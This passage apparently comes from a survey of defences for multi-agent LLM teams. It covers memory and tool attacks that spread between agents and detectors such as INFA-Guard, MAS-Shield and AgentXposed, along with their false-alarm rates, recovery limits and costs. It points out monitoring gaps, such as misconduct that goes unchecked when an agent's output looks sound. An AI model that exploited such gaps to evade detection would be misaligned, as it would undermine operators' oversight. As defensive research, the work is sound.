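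Kick helped with common-sense questions but considerably lowered accuracy in arithmetic, where Xie and colleagues had found a benefit. The drop may have occurred because Kick removed honest agents by mistake. Qwen3-235B agents had 90% accuracy in arithmetic with or without Kick. Whether removing agents helps seems to depend on the task, the attack and the model.

### Separating attackers from the agents they mislead

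INFA-Guard, published in January 2026, responds differently to attackers and to "infected" agents. An infected agent is an honest one that gave a good answer at first and a bad one after talking to others.

To measure how much infected agents add to the harm, the researchers let attackers start the spread in a single round. By the third round, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks when the defence dealt with the attackers but not the infected agents.

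INFA-Guard's graph network gives each agent one probability of being an attacker and another of being infected. It then checks these probabilities against the links between agents. An agent can be infected only by an agent that writes to it, so if an agent is flagged as infected but has no suspicious neighbours, either the flag is a false alarm or the detector has missed another agent.

To follow changes over time, INFA-Guard smooths the infection probability *P*:

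$$\bar P^{(t)} = 0.3\,P^{(t)} + 0.7\,\bar P^{(t-1)}$$

Suppose the checker in the invoice team had a smoothed probability of 0.20 and its latest reading is 0.80. The smoothed probability rises by 0.18 to 0.38. A rise of 0.05 or more makes the system look for a source among the checker's neighbours. If the coder's attack probability is 0.4 and no neighbour's infection probability is above 0.3, the system labels the coder an attacker. This can catch an attacker early, but the system could also replace an honest coder because the checker's behaviour changed.

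Across five attacks and two models, INFA-Guard lowered the share of agents behaving maliciously or answering wrongly by an average of 33 percentage points. For tool attacks with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the share from 67.5% to 2.1%, compared with 13.1% under G-Safeguard. When the researchers removed each component in turn, attack success rose most without the repair step, which acts after an alarm.

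In the INFA-Guard paper's own results, the success rate of tool attacks on Qwen3 agents was 3.7% with INFA-Guard and 0.3% with AgentSafe, although the paper says INFA-Guard had the lowest attack success in every scenario. INFA-Guard also did less well when Yan and colleagues compared it with their own system, PropGuard. In chain, tree and star teams, tool attacks affected 18% to 20% of agents with INFA-Guard and 41% to 48% with no defence. PropGuard reduced this to 6% to 8% in chain and tree teams.

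### What remains after containment

Suppose the coder in the invoice team copied a planted note into a shared guide, wrote a faulty program from it and gave the checker access to the company's bank account. Removing the coder would leave the guide, the program and the bank access in place.

Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery. Containment stops the harm from spreading. Recovery means finding the memories, files, credentials and permissions that the attack has already affected, repairing or revoking them, and checking that the system is safe again. It also has to cover any agents that a compromised agent created. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

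An operator can repair only what somebody has found. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, says that anyone who claims recovery should state which affected items the operator repaired and tested, which still cannot be reached, and what remains uncertain. It also says that users and auditors should be able to challenge the result and reopen the recovery.

Repairing an agent's poisoned memory can also damage content the agent should keep. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases passed the check for removing the malicious content, but only 62.5% passed both that check and the check that harmless memories had survived. So more than a quarter of the successful removals also damaged harmless memories.

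Rerunning a task also risks repeating actions that can't be undone. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may word its requests slightly differently the second time, and outside services may treat them as new. The agent could then pay the same supplier twice. A safer system would record every irreversible action and reuse the recorded result during the rerun. PropGuard would need such a record if one of the steps it repeats had sent a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* offer any way to roll back an agent's state.

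### When most alarms are false

If malicious agents are rare, most flagged agents may be honest. In layered teams, AgentXposed caught 77.5% of the agents that used suboptimal fixation, its highest recall for any covert behaviour. Assume a false-positive rate of 7.5% and one malicious agent in a hundred. Among 10,000 agents:

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 100 | 9,900 |
| Flagged agents | 77.5 | 742.5 |

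The precision is

$$\frac{77.5}{77.5 + 742.5} \approx 9\%$$

In the experiment, the same recall came with a precision of 84%, but malicious agents were far more common there.

At 9% precision, the detector flags about 9.6 honest agents for every malicious one. Removing every flagged agent is therefore worthwhile only if removing a malicious agent prevents at least 9.6 times as much harm as removing an honest one causes. Holding flagged agents' messages for a second check is much easier to justify. If holding an honest agent's messages does one-twentieth as much harm as removing the agent, then holding a malicious agent's messages needs to prevent only about half as much harm as a wrongful removal causes.

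False alarms also add up within a team. If they are independent, an automatic removal rule would break up 54% of teams of ten honest agents.

If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would again flag about 60 of the 77.5 malicious agents and about 56 of the 742.5 honest ones. Precision would rise from 9% to 52%, but recall would fall from 77.5% to 60%.

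The second check should use different evidence from the first so that their mistakes are independent. An operator with access to system prompts could choose to read only the 820 flagged agents' prompts, which would leave more than 90% of the prompts private. The operator could hold irreversible actions, such as payments, until the check is finished.

### A cheap first check and a stricter second one

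Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, describe a system that reserves its most expensive checks for doubtful cases. It works in three stages:

- It ranks agents by their number of links, how often they lie on the shortest route between other agents, and how quickly they can reach the rest of the team. Only the top 30% get a routine check.
- Three small models, which the system picks at random, each vote to pass the agent's output or escalate it. One vote to escalate is enough.
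- A panel of stronger models then reviews the escalated output and decides by majority vote.

The system checks an important agent's output and traces back through the agents that contributed to it only if that output is bad. This saves work, but an agent that wasted tokens or leaked private information could go undetected if the output is sound.

In the main test, one of six working agents was malicious. The attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, and MAS-Shield recovered 19.8 of them. Checking only the important agents was only slightly less accurate than checking all of them. In tree-shaped teams answering common-sense questions, accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.2% when the system checked every agent and 86.4% when it chose agents at random.

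In teams with no attacker, the panel's stricter second check reduced the false-positive rate to 2–3%, from 11–13% with the small models alone. A similar reduction in the example of 10,000 agents would leave about 160 honest agents flagged instead of 742.5. Precision would rise to about 32% if the panel cleared no malicious agents. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measure the team's accuracy but not how many attackers the panel wrongly clears, so that condition is untested.

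### What the defences cost to run

The published costs use different units and points of comparison.

| Defence | Reported extra cost | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| PsySafe's Doctor | No figure | – |
| AgentXposed | 65% for input, about 206% for output | The detector's tokens relative to the agents' tokens |
| INFA-Guard | 7% for input, 9% for output | The detector's tokens relative to the agents' tokens |
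| SentinelNet | 4.6–5.0% | Time added during attacks, compared with no detector |
| MAS-Shield | 13.9% without an attack, 25.6% on average with one | Time added, compared with no defence |

The Doctor takes more computation when agents fail its test more often. A team of three has to give 36 answers before it starts work. If each agent needs two rewrites, the total rises to 108 answers and six new prompts. This computation doesn't grow with the length of the conversation, unless the operator repeats the test later.

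AgentXposed uses many tokens because it keeps scoring agents as they talk and then questions them. *INFA-Guard* reports almost the same token use for Guide and Kick, so detection accounts for nearly all of it. The same comparison lists G-Safeguard at 0% because its graph network uses no language-model tokens, but the network still needs computing power, which a token count leaves out.

Token counts don't convert directly into money either. All the language-model detectors in that comparison ran on GPT-4o, while the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3. If a detector's model costs more per token than the agents' model, the bill rises by a larger percentage than the token count.

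Feng and Pan found that SentinelNet added 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to debates that took 27 to 30 seconds. The percentage increase was small partly because the debates were slow. A delay of 1.4 seconds would add 20% to a seven-second debate. Elapsed time also doesn't measure the total computing power used, since eight detectors running in parallel may finish as quickly as one while using eight times as much.

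MAS-Shield's best-known figure is a reduction of over 70%, which the paper describes in different places as a saving in delay, overhead or auditing costs. When nobody attacks, MAS-Shield adds 13.9% to running time, compared with 48.0% for majority voting. That is a 71% cut in added time, but total running time falls by only about 23%. Under attack, added time falls from 46.7% to 25.6%, a cut of about 45%. These savings come from the whole system, including its small first-stage models, so they don't show how much time is saved by checking only the important agents.

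The 71% is a saving relative to another defence, while SentinelNet's 5% is an increase over having no detector, so the two can't be compared. The closest comparison is between the 5% and the 25.6%, which both measure time added during an attack. But these figures come from different models, tasks and team sizes, so they don't show that SentinelNet would add less time on the same job.

SentinelNet and INFA-Guard have to learn from labelled attacks, while MAS-Shield requires no training. The running overhead excludes this training, as well as the work a team loses when a defence wrongly removes an honest agent.
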